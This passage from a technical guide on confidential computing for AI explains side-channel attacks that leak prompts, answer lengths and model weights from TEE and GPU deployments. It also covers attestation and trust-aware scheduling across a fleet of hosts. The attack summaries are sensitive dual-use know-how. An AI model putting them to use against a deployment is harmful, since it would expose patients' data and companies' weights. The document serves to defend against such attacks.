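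The operator may also be dishonest, and in POE and TEE Anchor it can be the party that signs. Its signature then protects the hospital from false machines elsewhere but not from the operator itself. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members may visit a machine, attach tamper-evident radio tags and vote on whether to add it to the register. Although this costs more than a certificate, a hospital that seriously distrusts its operator needs someone else to inspect the servers.

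Tampering before delivery is harder to deal with. Someone with access to a server during shipping could extract its attestation key. The operator would then unknowingly register the compromised chip, and the attacker could forge reports that carry an endorsed identifier. With POE, resetting an Intel server on arrival should help, because the reset creates a new identifier and the operator can endorse only that one. TEE Anchor uses a different Intel identifier, and Sakurai lists support for resettable identifiers as future work, so POE currently seems the better choice for second-hand Intel servers.

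A reset does not remove an interposer already in the machine. Before signing anything, the operator has to open each new server, inspect the memory modules and slots, and record who inspected them.

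## Finding what still leaks through timing, traffic and memory patterns

A side channel lets someone infer information from how a computation behaves, even while its data stay encrypted. The time a model takes, the size of its messages and the memory addresses it writes to can all depend on the hospital's scans or the company's weights. Someone can watch these patterns without forging any evidence, and attestation won't reveal that they are watching.

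Most leakage measurements come from ordinary GPUs or from models running on CPUs, so anyone judging a confidential GPU often has to extrapolate from other hardware. Forough and colleagues list side channels in models that generate text token by token as an open research problem.

### Answers

A language model usually sends each token as soon as it is ready. TLS encrypts the token but does not hide its length. Suppose every message has 100 bytes of overhead and an answer begins with the tokens "No", " acute" and " fracture", which have 2, 6 and 9 characters. Someone watching the network sees messages of 102, 106 and 109 bytes. These lengths narrow down the possible words, and the number of messages gives the answer's length in tokens. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 attack by Weiss and colleagues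 that recovered response tokens from encrypted traffic.

No TEE can stop this leak, because the answer has to leave the TEE to reach the hospital. It is the first leak to fix, since an attacker only needs to see the network traffic. Padding every token to 32 bytes would make all the messages 132 bytes long. If they averaged 105 bytes before, that is 26% more traffic, but only 13.5 kilobytes more for a 500-token answer.

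Padding does not hide the number of tokens. Sending them in batches of 20 reveals only a rough count, but at 50 tokens per second the reader waits 0.4 seconds for each batch. For a short finding, the hospital doesn't need streaming. The software can finish the answer, pad it to a fixed size and send it at a fixed time after the request, but every answer then takes as long as the slowest one.

Song and colleagues estimated the length of answers without seeing any network traffic. The attacker and victim were tenants with separate GPUs in the same server. The attacker, who had no special privileges, repeatedly timed how long their GPU took to read their own data from the server's main memory. These reads slowed down while the victim's GPU was writing to memory behind the same memory controller. The slowdown lasted as long as the victim's model was generating text, so the attacker could use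 its duration to estimate the length of the answer.

Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.998, where 1 means the order matched perfectly. This range includes only runs where the attacker could tell where one request ended and the next began. With the three larger models, the attacker could do this in six of nine runs. When models stopped generating on their own, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

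The attacker could sometimes also tell that a model had refused a request, because refusals tend to be short. Balanced accuracy reached 95.5% on a small Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. The method failed on Mistral-7B, which answered most of the forbidden prompts at full length.

Song and colleagues report no test in confidential mode. In ordinary mode, transfers through bounce buffers gave no signal, which suggests that confidential mode's staging buffers might weaken the channel. The leak also depended on models that keep some of their weights in main memory and write to it steadily, at about 2 gigabytes per second or more. A standard vLLM server that moved only its working memory to main memory did not leak. If the hospital keeps everything on the GPU, which it should do anyway for speed, it is probably at little risk from this attack.

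If a model needs main memory, the operator can put tenants on separate memory controllers. This reduced the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3, but it leaves less freedom in placing jobs. Alternatively, the victim can keep accessing the same 256 mebibytes of memory whatever it is doing. With this defence, even a retrained attacker could only guess, though Song and colleagues did not measure how much it slows the victim.

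Tenants who share a single GPU are more exposed. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a leak between GPU partitions through the hardware that moves memory pages between processor and GPU. The leak let an attacker estimate how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Renting a whole GPU avoids the problem but costs more than renting a partition.

### Prompts and scans

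A customer can sometimes learn another customer's prompt by timing their own requests. Serving software often stores its work on text it has already processed, so a request that reuses the text gets its first token sooner. Song and colleagues describe SpliceLeak, an attack in which an ordinary client uses this timing to recover another user's prompt from a system that adds retrieved documents to prompts. A TEE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker uses the service as intended. The hospital should insist on a separate store for its own requests, although the model will then repeat some work.

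The operator can watch memory instead. A scan passes through the virtual machine's memory before it reaches the GPU. On SEV-SNP without ciphertext hiding, the hypervisor can look there, without an interposer, for the repeated ciphertext that TEE.fail exploited.

In *CipherSteal*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues used patterns in memory writes to recover the inputs of neural networks inside TEEs. Their research artifact includes thousands of recovery examples and identifies vulnerable code in PyTorch, TensorFlow and programs built with the TVM and Glow compilers.

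Such attacks reveal only values that repeat. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) removed that limit by using an ordinary memory-management feature of SEV-SNP. The hypervisor can ask for a page to be moved to a new address, and the processor then re-encrypts it for that address. An attacker who can also get chosen data into the virtual machine, for example as network traffic, can test a guess at a secret by comparing the ciphertexts of the two at the same address, which match if the guess is right.

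The processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so guessing a random key would take about 2^127 attempts on average. But some programs change or copy data one byte at a time, and each byte has only 256 possible values. Guessing the bytes separately takes at most:

16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses

Schlüter and colleagues recovered passwords, cryptographic keys and website login cookies. They did not attack a language model, but a prompt passes through the same memory, and ordinary text is easier to guess than a random key.

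AMD learned of Heracles in January 2025 and in May published a feature that restricts page moves, which it called a feature update and not a mitigation. The restriction makes the operator's memory management less flexible, for example when resizing a running virtual machine. Ciphertext hiding, available on Zen 5, is the better remedy because it also blocks the older attacks that only watch for repeated ciphertext. The researchers could not turn it on in their own machines, so they could not say how much it slows them.

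TDX prevents the hypervisor from reading ciphertext, but prompts can still leak in other ways. *TDXRay* exploits traces that a program leaves in hardware it shares with the hypervisor. According to its project page, the attacks affect anyone who runs language models on sensitive prompts in TDX under an untrusted hypervisor. Intel excludes such side channels from its threat model, so the software has to defend against them.

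Constant-time code defends against timing and memory-access leaks by performing the same steps and accessing the same addresses whatever the data are. Cryptographic libraries often work this way, but AI software mostly does not. For example, a program that splits a prompt into tokens might look up each piece of text in a table. To hide which entry it needs, it would have to read the whole table every time, which could be slow for a large vocabulary.

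### Model weights

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses ciphertext patterns to generate substitute weights for a neural network inside a TEE. The substitutes reached 77 to 97% test accuracy on the network's task, across various versions of PyTorch and compiled programs. The attacker therefore gets a working imitation, but not necessarily the original weights. The attack works without knowledge of the network's structure or valid inputs for it.

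This result probably does not apply to layers that run on a confidential GPU, because the host cannot read the GPU's protected memory and repeated data are encrypted differently each time they cross the link. Any part of the model that runs on the CPU is still exposed on SEV-SNP, and ciphertext hiding is again the remedy.

Activation functions, the simple calculations between a network's layers, can also leak weights. Many implementations run different instructions or read different memory depending on their input. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) used these differences to recover the first layer's weights from Intel SGX enclaves with an average error below 1%. Constant-time versions would prevent this, but they would have to do the work for every case each time.

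### Splitting a model between a TEE and an ordinary GPU

Some designs do without a confidential GPU. They keep a small part of the work in a processor's TEE and send the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU, which the operator can read. The model company first shuffles the weights, and only the TEE knows the secret order. To hide that order, the TEE adds random noise m to its data a before sending them out. Leaving out the shuffling, a layer with weights W works like this:

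1. The TEE sends a + m to the GPU.
2. The GPU returns (a + m)W, which equals aW + mW.
3. The TEE subtracts mW and keeps aW.

Calculating mW takes as much work as the calculation the TEE was meant to hand over. For the 32-layer model LLaMA-3 8B, it takes more than 70 milliseconds per layer on the processor, or over two seconds per token. A common shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors and their results in advance, then mix them in new proportions each time. With ten vectors, this takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer.

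*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that the shortcut breaks the protection. The data in this layer have 14,336 dimensions, but the noise is always a mixture of the same ten vectors, so it varies in only ten directions. An operator who collects slightly more than ten samples of the noise can work out those directions, filter the noise out and recover the secret order.

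This took about 6.2 minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for one layer of a model with 405 billion parameters. At that rate, the smaller model would take roughly:

32 layers × 6.2 minutes = 198 minutes, or 3.3 hours

The stolen model scored 82.34% on a mathematics benchmark, the same as the original, and ran 13 times faster because it no longer needed the TEE. The same weakness defeats systems that check an ordinary GPU's work by hiding test calculations with known answers among the real ones. The operator can recognise the tests, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

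Storing more noise vectors lengthens the attack only in proportion to their number. Generating fresh noise for every calculation would stop the attack, but Saini and colleagues found that this made the model 37 to 55 times slower. In one test, the first token took 187 seconds instead of 3.6.

They simulated the protection schemes to test the attacks and measured speed on an SGX server with an ordinary A100 GPU. The attacks work even if the TEE is perfectly secure, so a more secure processor would not help. A confidential GPU slows the model far less than splitting it does, so there is little reason to split the model where such a GPU is available. If the company must use an ordinary GPU, it should not send valuable weights to an operator it distrusts.

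### Model architecture

On an ordinary server, PCIe traffic can reveal a model's architecture, including the number, type and size of its layers. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed whole neural networks exactly from this traffic. Confidential mode encrypts the weights and programs sent over the PCIe connection, but some information about the traffic is still visible.

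The tests by Gu and colleagues on an H100 are the main evidence from a GPU in confidential mode. They looked at six paths between the processor and the GPU:

| Path | What the host could observe or change | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Contents encrypted, but message headers, queue positions and memory addresses readable; host could reorder, repeat or drop commands | Encrypt this information too |
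| Memory transfers through the same processor | Contents encrypted, but timing reveals large transfers | Constant-time commands or random delays |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | Contents encrypted, but a counter shows when a report arrives | None proposed, because faults are rare |
| Unified Virtual Memory, which moves data between processor and GPU automatically | Most traffic encrypted; set-up commands readable but signed; some queue pointers and completion signals unprotected | Encrypt the exposed fields |
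| Erasing GPU memory | Commands readable but signed; completion signals unprotected | Explanation from NVIDIA; an unused key in the driver might later encrypt the commands |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the libraries are closed | Protect data, programs and launch settings |

The command headers can reveal a command's type with high accuracy when the command takes up more than one queue entry. Across 4,394 timed transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. Gu and colleagues did not try to reconstruct a model from these signals. An operator might be able to recognise a familiar model by its pattern of commands, but that is a guess.

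The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, and their paper mentions no reply. Only NVIDIA can encrypt the remaining unencrypted headers. Adding random delays would further slow commands that confidential mode already slows. The model company can reduce the number of visible events by using CUDA graphs and keeping the weights on the GPU, both of which also improve speed.

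*CloakLM* adds a software defence that limits PCIe traffic and scatters the weights across GPU memory, which makes a raw copy hard to reassemble. Jain and colleagues report speeds close to normal. The design depends on the host's software being trustworthy, so it can't replace confidential mode, but it might be a useful addition against someone who can probe the GPU's memory chips.

### Dedicated hosts, profiling tools and timers

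A dedicated host keeps other tenants away from the hospital's GPUs and memory controllers. However, the hospital may pay for eight GPUs when its model needs four, as it already would with NVIDIA's confidential containers.

This does not keep out the operator. Song and colleagues found that a program on the processor could also detect a GPU's memory traffic, with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested this in ordinary mode too, but an operator could run such a program on any host.

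Disabling profiling tools, as confidential mode already does with the GPU's performance counters, has little downside in production. Developers lose a way to find slow code, so they need a separate test machine without real scans. Disabling these tools would not have stopped the attack between GPUs, which used the timer on the attacker's own GPU rather than performance counters. An operator could make that timer less precise for every tenant, but in confidential mode the software that selects fast GPU routines also depends on it.

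## Setting trust levels and scheduling workloads by them

Hosts that pass attestation can still differ in firmware, physical security and GPU protection. A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to hosts, has to take these differences into account and match each job to a host that meets its needs. If it treats all attested hosts as equal, it could send the hospital's scans to a server with a known flaw, or fill the best-protected servers with work on public data.

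### Earlier systems for placing work on trusted hosts

OpenStack, an open-source system for running clouds, had an early version of this called trusted compute pools. OpenStack's *Remove deprecated TrustedFilter*, the code change that deleted the feature, includes its old instructions. It worked like this:

1. Each host started with an Intel security feature that measured its BIOS, hypervisor and operating system.
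2. An attestation server challenged the host and compared the measurements with known good values.
3. A customer chose a type of virtual machine that the administrator had marked as trusted.
4. The scheduler removed every host that the attestation server did not rate as trusted, and chose from the rest.

The scheduler reused each check's result for 60 seconds by default. A host was either trusted or untrusted. The check showed only that the operator's software was unmodified, and did not stop that software from accessing the customer's memory. The developers called the filter "incomplete and not tested" and planned no replacement.

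NIST, the US standards institute, added location as a scheduling criterion in a 2015 report on trusted geolocation in the cloud, and applied the idea to containers in 2021. In its prototypes, an administrator stored a tag, such as the server's country, in the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The scheduler placed a workload only on hosts with good measurements and a permitted tag. Like a site endorsement, the tag is only as reliable as the person who assigned it, and it does not change if someone moves the server.

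Other early work treated protected memory as a scarce resource, because SGX enclaves had to share a limited pool of it. Kubernetes placed applications by the memory they requested. *SGX-Aware Container Orchestration for Heterogeneous Clusters* (2018) describes a scheduler that used measurements of how much protected memory each host was actually using. It could either pack applications onto few hosts or spread them out.

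### Node labels and Confidential Containers

Kubernetes calls each host a node and runs applications in pods, which are groups of one or more containers on the same node. Its scheduler first rules out the nodes that cannot run a pod, then scores the rest. An administrator can give nodes labels, such as "confidential", and a pod can require a label. An administrator can also reserve confidential nodes with taints, which keep pods off a node unless their settings allow it.

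A label is only text in the cluster's database, and anyone with enough access to the control plane can change it. It is useful for security only if another system updates it from attestation results.

Keylime, an open-source attestation system for machines with a TPM, can supply those results. *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2024) connects a modified version of Keylime to Kubernetes. A machine receives the credentials to join the cluster only after it passes attestation, which is stronger than labelling it, and it loses its permissions if it fails later.

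In 50 test runs with a laptop as the node, attestation added an average of 10.28 seconds to joining the cluster, which took 20.91 seconds in total. When the laptop was started with an unknown kernel, the verifier reported the failure within 7 seconds, but a node that failed attestation kept its full access to the local network. The TPM attests only how the node started, so the node's owner could still read a workload's memory.

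Confidential Containers, an open-source project, uses Kata Containers to run each pod in its own small virtual machine inside a TEE, and Trustee to check the evidence and release secrets. In Red Hat's version, software on each node detects the GPUs and labels the node. Each pod specifies a Kubernetes runtime class, which determines whether it uses confidential or ordinary GPUs. The label shows only that the node has suitable hardware. If the pod uses the confidential class, an agent in its virtual machine later sends Trustee evidence that the protection is on.

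As of May 2026, Red Hat's version had three limits that affected scheduling. A cluster could use AMD or Intel processors for its TEEs but not both, so the hospital's operator would need separate clusters for its AMD and Intel sites. A pod could have only one confidential GPU, which ruled out models that needed more than one. All the NVIDIA GPUs in a node had to use the same runtime class until someone reconfigured them.

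Protecting a whole node instead of each pod avoids some of these problems. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a version of Kubernetes from Confidential.ai that supports both approaches. If the whole node is one confidential virtual machine, its pods can share GPUs, but only ordinary Linux isolation separates the pods from each other. A separate virtual machine for each pod gives hardware isolation but uses a few hundred more megabytes of memory per pod. If a cloud provider has to create that virtual machine, starting the pod takes tens of seconds longer. The hospital should accept a protected node only if no other customer has pods on it.

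### Tests of schedulers that check security

The clearest published test is in *SQUIRO* (Pedone and Giusto, 2026), whose scheduler also chooses quantum computers for jobs that need them. One experiment tested only security and placement, simulating 50 nodes and 150 pods in 30 runs with ten security checks. Research pods required none of the checks, enterprise pods required four, and regulated pods required all ten.

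| Scheduler | All pods with requirements met | Regulated pods with requirements met | Nodes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Kubernetes, without security data | 81% | 26% | 50 |
| Like Kubernetes, with labels and taints | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| SQUIRO | 100% | 100% | 21–23 |

The scores of 100% follow from the design, because the schedulers had correct data about every node and enforced the same checks that the experiment counted. The result shows that ordinary labels are enough when they are accurate, but not what happens when they are out of date or false.

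SQUIRO used fewer nodes because it planned all the pods together. In another experiment, though, its average planning time rose from 0.27 seconds for 10 nodes to 21 seconds for 75. With 75 nodes, 60% of runs reached the 30-second limit, while the Kubernetes-like scheduler took less than 0.1 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a training job that lasts weeks, but it is too long for a service that starts new pods every few seconds.

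No published test seems to measure placement on a live fleet of confidential GPUs. Patidar and colleagues run a production network that schedules work only on nodes with valid attestation. Agar's *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* describes the Chutes network, which does the same. Neither source gives figures for how well placement works.

### Defining a trust level

A single score for each host hides differences that matter. SQUIRO calculates a score out of 100 alongside its strict checks, but Pedone and Giusto describe how it could mislead, since a node with a score of 84 would still be a poor choice for a job that requires a security certification the node lacks. Thijsman and colleagues found that a pass-or-fail result is also too crude, because a node with an unlisted newer kernel fails even though it could safely run less sensitive work.

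A trust level should therefore keep several properties separate:

| Property | Values, weakest first | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | None; protected node shared with other customers; confidential virtual machine for one customer | Processor's report and approved image |
| GPU coverage | None; GPUs protected but NVLink unencrypted; GPUs and all links in use protected | GPU reports |
| Firmware state | Below the required versions; current | Versions in the reports |
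| Site endorsement | None; signed by the operator; signed by an independent inspector | Certificate for the chip |
| Evidence age | Older; newer | Time of the last successful check |

A host qualifies for a job if, for every property p:

host[p] ≥ required[p]

A job that runs on several hosts has the weakest value among them for each property:

job[p] = min(host[p] over all its hosts)

If a job uses one endorsed host with old firmware and one unendorsed host with current firmware, its trust level is "unendorsed, old firmware", which is weaker than either host's. This reflects the risk, since both hosts may hold the same model weights and an attacker can choose which one to attack.

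Some properties, such as the country where a host is located, have no natural order, so the job needs a list of permitted values for them. An owner can also accept more than one combination of values. For example, Agar explains that the host's software has no path to the NVLink connections on Hopper servers, so reading their traffic would require an interposer. The hospital might therefore accept unencrypted NVLink at a site with an independent endorsement but require encryption elsewhere. It should list each acceptable combination in full, so that a high value on one property cannot compensate for a low value on another.

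### Filtering hosts before ranking them

The scheduler first removes every host that does not qualify, and only then considers cost or speed:

```
place(job):
    eligible = free hosts where host[p] >= job.required[p]
               for every property p
    if count(eligible) < job.size:
        return WAIT
    sort eligible by (number of job types the host could serve, cost)
    chosen = first job.size hosts in eligible
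    reserve all of chosen together
    attest every chosen host again
    if any host fails:
        release chosen, exclude the failed hosts, start again
    return chosen
```

The algorithm never lowers the requirement when too few hosts qualify. It also reserves all of a job's hosts at once, because otherwise two jobs that each need 24 hosts could each take 20 from a group of 40 and wait forever.

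Sorting hosts by how many job types they can run sends each job to the least versatile hosts that qualify, which saves the best-protected ones for jobs that need them. Pedone and Giusto tested the opposite preference, favouring safer hosts among those that qualify. This raised the average match between pods and nodes from 81.0 to 84.7 out of 100 and increased costs by 3.4%. That could be worthwhile when the fleet has plenty of spare capacity. When top-level hosts are scarce, it is better to include all the protection a job needs in its requirement and save better-protected hosts for other jobs.

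### Enforcing the choice through key release

The operator runs the scheduler and could ignore the filter or mark an old host as current. The scheduler's choice is therefore only advisory for the hospital, and key release enforces the requirement.

A scheduler that checks trust levels mainly prevents wasted starts and delays. Suppose a scheduler without this check sends the hospital's job to a host with old firmware. The job starts and requests the key to the scans, but the key broker refuses because the firmware version is too low. The operator has wasted some computing time, but the scans are still encrypted. Likewise, the 74% of regulated pods that the simulation's basic scheduler misplaced would have failed to start instead of leaking data.

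This works only if the broker checks the same properties the scheduler does. A broker that checked only processor and GPU evidence would release the key to an unendorsed host. The hospital should write its requirement in one signed file and give it to both the scheduler and the broker.

*Confidential AI* notes that two pods on the same protected node produce the same hardware evidence, so the broker also has to identify which pod is making a request. In Asad and colleagues' design, software inside the protected node checks each container's hash against a signed list before starting it. The control plane can request an unapproved container, but the node will not run it.

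Withholding keys does nothing for a job that has no secrets, such as one that processes public data. If its results must be trustworthy, the broker can give approved hosts a signing key, so that only their results have a valid signature.

### Attesting workers before they share weights

Training on several hosts sends sensitive data between them. The part of the job on each host, called a worker, processes some of the scans and calculates gradients, which indicate how to adjust the model's weights. The workers combine their gradients over the network, and these gradients can reveal information about the scans. NVIDIA states that Confidential Containers does not protect network connections between applications, so the workers have to protect this traffic themselves.

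Each worker also needs to know that the other end of a connection is an approved worker in a suitable TEE. The procedure below follows C8s, with the job's identity added:

1. Each worker creates a key pair inside its TEE.
2. It sends the verifier its processor and GPU evidence, which covers the verifier's nonce and a hash of the worker's public key.
3. The verifier checks the evidence against the job's required trust level. It then issues a short-lived certificate for the public key and names the job in it.
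4. When two workers connect, each checks the other's certificate and confirms that it names the same job.
5. They share weights and gradients only if both checks pass.

A job with 24 workers has:

24 × 23 ÷ 2 = 276 possible pairs

If each of the 24 workers examined every other worker's full evidence, they would need 552 checks. With certificates, the verifier examines each worker's evidence once, and the workers check each other's certificates, which is much quicker.

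Putting the job's name in the certificate stops the operator from starting another copy of the approved software and connecting it to the hospital's job. The verifier must take that name from the measured settings or from a secret that the hospital provided, because the control plane could supply a false one.

Certificates make the verifier a valuable target, since anyone who stole its signing key could admit a false worker. Someone who stole a worker's private key could impersonate that worker until its certificate expired, so Asad and colleagues issue certificates that last hours instead of days.

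Their software redirects a pod's TCP traffic through encrypted connections without changing the application. Training software may use other protocols for speed, so the operator should block any traffic that does not take the encrypted route. The hospital should ask to see this tested.

The network design can rule out training jobs that span several hosts. Chutes runs each server as a separate Kubernetes cluster with no communication between servers. Agar chose this design because an attacker who took over one host in a shared cluster might reach the others. The design works well for inference when each model fits on one server, but a 24-host training job needs its hosts to communicate.

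In *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2022), the provider's management software chooses the machines and collects their attestation reports. Because this software may be malicious, the customer verifies every report before setting up secure channels.

The design can also include accelerators without a TEE by placing them behind a trusted controller that checks all their traffic. A tamper-detecting enclosure houses the controller and accelerators. Simulated AI workloads ran 0.42 to 8% slower. A commercial version could make some ordinary hosts suitable for sensitive jobs, but changing a host's label would not provide the same protection.

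### Placing three jobs on 100 hosts

Suppose the operator now has 100 hosts. Every confidential host has protected GPUs and recent evidence. Of these hosts, only those in the first group have AMD processors.

| Group | Hosts | Medical training | Private inference | Public-data job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential, endorsed, current firmware (18 AMD, 22 Intel) | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential, endorsed, old firmware | 20 | No | No | Yes |
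| Confidential, current firmware, no endorsement | 25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary | 15 | No | No | Yes |

The hospital wants to train a model on patient scans using 24 hosts. It requires hosts with confidential hardware, current firmware and a site endorsement, and 40 qualify.

A company wants 20 hosts for private inference on its internal documents. It wants to protect the documents from the host's software but accepts the risk of a physical attack, so it does not require an endorsement, and 65 hosts qualify.

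The public-data job needs 30 hosts and can use any of the 100.

The algorithm places the public-data job on the 15 ordinary hosts and on 15 of the hosts with old firmware, since neither group can run the other two jobs. It fills the ordinary hosts first because they are cheaper. It places private inference on 20 of the 25 unendorsed hosts and medical training on 24 of the 40 hosts in the top group. That leaves 26 hosts free, including 16 in the top group.

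The ranking matters even with this much spare capacity. If the public-data and inference jobs arrived first and the scheduler chose at random among qualifying hosts, each job would take about 12 hosts from the top group, leaving only about 16. The medical job could not start, although half of the fleet would be free and better placement would have fit all three jobs.

The medical job has to use both makers' processors, because neither maker has 24 hosts in the top group. If it uses all 22 Intel hosts and two AMD ones, the Intel and AMD hosts would be in different clusters with Red Hat's software, so the operator would need another system to run the job.

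### Responding when a flaw demotes 18 hosts

Now suppose researchers publish a flaw like Mior that affects all 18 AMD hosts and has no complete fix. The firmware on those hosts no longer counts as current, so only 22 hosts meet the hospital's requirement, two fewer than the medical job needs.

Before anyone decides how to continue, the hospital and the operator should contain the problem:

1. The hospital and the model company change their brokers' policies to refuse the affected processors. If AMD later publishes a fixed version, they can set it as the minimum.
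2. The operator lowers the hosts' trust level in the scheduler, which stops new sensitive jobs from going there.
3. The medical job saves an encrypted checkpoint, a copy of its progress, from an Intel host. It then stops both AMD workers.
4. The hospital and the model company decide whether to treat the scans and weights on those two hosts as exposed. If so, they replace the keys those hosts received.
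5. After an update, each host has to pass attestation again before it can return to the top group.

C8s automates part of this. When someone raises the minimum firmware version, workers below it cannot renew their certificates, and they lose their connections when their current certificates expire. Asad and colleagues prefer this to a separate system for revoking certificates because there is less to maintain. But waiting for certificates to expire is too slow for a serious flaw, since the Fabricked attack took less than two milliseconds and a certificate may have hours left. The other workers should also check a signed list of banned hosts, which can take effect within minutes.

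In Patidar and colleagues' network, a node that fails attestation immediately leaves the scheduling pool, and Kubernetes moves its work elsewhere. That suits inference, because another host can take over new requests, but a training job that loses a worker usually stops and has to restart from its last checkpoint.

The hospital then has three ways to continue. The table assumes that the job would take 30 days on 24 hosts and had just started.

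| Choice | Total time | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for two more qualifying hosts | 30 days plus the wait | None |
| Shrink the job to 22 hosts | About 32.7 days | None |
| Allow two AMD hosts by signed exception | 30 days | The whole job falls to the AMD hosts' firmware level |

**Waiting** need not depend on AMD, because the operator can update Intel hosts instead. Five of the endorsed Intel hosts with old firmware are idle, and updating two would bring the job back to 24 hosts. A site endorsement tied to the chip's identifier would still be valid after the update. The operator could also move the public-data job from the other 15 Intel hosts to the demoted AMD hosts, then update all 20 Intel hosts. The top group would then have 42 hosts, more than before the flaw.

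If no update is available, the wait could last months, as it has for Mior. The 22 Intel hosts should do other work in the meantime.

**Shrinking the job** increases the time in proportion to the lost hosts, if the software scales perfectly:

30 days × 24 ÷ 22 = 32.7 days

This is better than waiting more than 2.7 days, provided the job can run on 22 hosts. If each copy of the model needs eight hosts, the original job ran three copies, and 22 hosts have room for only two. The job would then use 16 hosts and take 45 days, so waiting up to 15 days would be better. The training team may also need to adjust how many scans the job processes in each step.

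**A signed exception** lets the job start at full size, but the operator should not be able to grant it. The hospital must sign for the scans and the model company for the weights. The exception should list the job, the two chips, the flaw and an expiry date, and each broker should check the signature before releasing a key.

If the two AMD hosts out of 24 were compromised, about 8% of the scans would be exposed. However, if every worker has a full copy of the weights, one compromised host exposes the whole model. Giving the two AMD hosts only public data would protect the scans better, but they would still receive gradients from the other workers.

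For the medical job, updating two Intel hosts is the best choice if it takes less than about three days. Otherwise, the hospital should shrink the job if the software allows it. A delay in training is unlikely to harm patients, so an exception would be hard to justify. An exception might be reasonable for a service that reads urgent scans, if the only alternative were to stop reading them.

In the example, one flaw can also remove many hosts at once. To keep a 24-host job running after losing either maker's processors, the operator would need 24 qualifying AMD hosts and 24 qualifying Intel hosts, or 48 in total, and the original fleet had only 40. Spare hosts with the same maker's processors help when a power supply breaks, but not when those processors have a flaw.

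### Preventing placement failures

Stale labels are the most likely failure. A host might pass attestation in the morning, then restart with older firmware and keep its "current" label. The label should have an expiry time, and the scheduler should treat an expired or missing label as a failed attestation. Kubernetes normally checks a required label only when it places a pod, so removing the label does not stop a pod already running. A "NoExecute" taint removes running pods that do not tolerate it, but it cannot recall keys those pods have already received.

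An operator might also swap hosts after the check by giving an approved host's name to another machine. Patidar and colleagues make this harder by tying each virtual machine to the network address it used at its first attestation. If the address changes, the owner has to request a new virtual machine. But machines at the same site may share one public address, so a matching address does not prove that the hardware is the same. The scheduler should record the chip's identifier when it reserves a host, and the broker should confirm that identifier in new evidence before it releases a key.

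Silent fallback happens when no confidential host is free and a job runs on an ordinary one without anyone noticing. A Kubernetes pod can either require a node label or only prefer it, and a pod that only prefers it will start on an unlabelled node if no labelled one is available. In Red Hat's software, someone could also switch a pod to the runtime class for ordinary GPUs, which involves no attestation. If the scans arrived unencrypted, the program would process them there and appear to work normally. The hospital should encrypt its inputs so that the program cannot read them without the broker's key, and should test this by sending a job to an ordinary host.

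Scarce top-level capacity makes the other failures more tempting, because an operator with a long queue has a reason to delay firmware updates that take hosts out of service, or to press customers for exceptions. The operator can reserve some top-level hosts for jobs that need them, which may leave those hosts idle at times, or lend them to less sensitive jobs that it can stop at short notice. The hospital should ask how long its jobs would wait under each arrangement, and how many qualifying hosts would be left if either AMD or Intel had a serious flaw.

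## Keeping the evidence current and recording it for later checks

A host that qualifies at the start of the hospital's training job may no longer qualify a month later. Its first attestation report is still genuine, but researchers may have found a flaw in the firmware it lists, the chip maker may have revoked the chip's certificate, or an attacker may have taken control of the running software, so the hospital has to repeat the check during the job. It should also keep a record of each check, because someone may ask months later which machines processed the scans.

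### What a repeat check can detect

When a host attests again, the verifier checks the new report against the latest firmware data and revocation lists. This catches a newly discovered firmware flaw or a revoked certificate. It rarely catches an attack on the running software, because such an attack leaves the launch measurement unchanged. Approved software can record a planned update in its measurement registers, but an intruder would not record their own code there.

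GPU evidence has the same gap. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) point out in *WarpGuard* that existing GPU attestation checks a program only when it loads. They reproduced an attack in which a memory error makes an unmodified GPU program jump to the wrong code. Their system records the path a program takes and compares it with the permitted paths. On a small NVIDIA board for robots, it slowed eight AI models by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9 when it recorded only function calls, and by 15.5 to 120 when it recorded every block of code. That is too slow for the hospital's training job. Restarting the workers from the approved image at some checkpoints adds less overhead and removes malicious code that exists only in memory, but it doesn't fix the flaw that allowed the attack.

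Ordinary attestation is quick to repeat. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing evidence from a TDX virtual machine and an H100 took 0.7 to 1.6 seconds. Doing this every hour would take less than 0.05% of a host's time.

The verifier also needs to know that each report is recent. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) lists three methods: nonces, timestamps from synchronised clocks, and epoch IDs, which one server regularly replaces and sends to every host. Epoch IDs suit a job with 24 workers because the verifier doesn't have to challenge each one separately, but a report may be as old as the current epoch. Timestamps are riskier here because the operator may control the host's clock. The hospital should still use a nonce whenever a host asks for a key.

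### How long a revoked host can keep receiving keys

Suppose the verifier downloads revocation lists once a day and its results last an hour. In the worst case:

1. At 00:00 on Monday, the verifier downloads the latest list.
2. At 00:01, the chip maker revokes a host's certificate.
3. At 23:59, the host attests again. The verifier still has the old list, so it issues a result that lasts until 00:59 on Tuesday.
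4. At 00:00 on Tuesday, the verifier downloads the new list and starts refusing the host.
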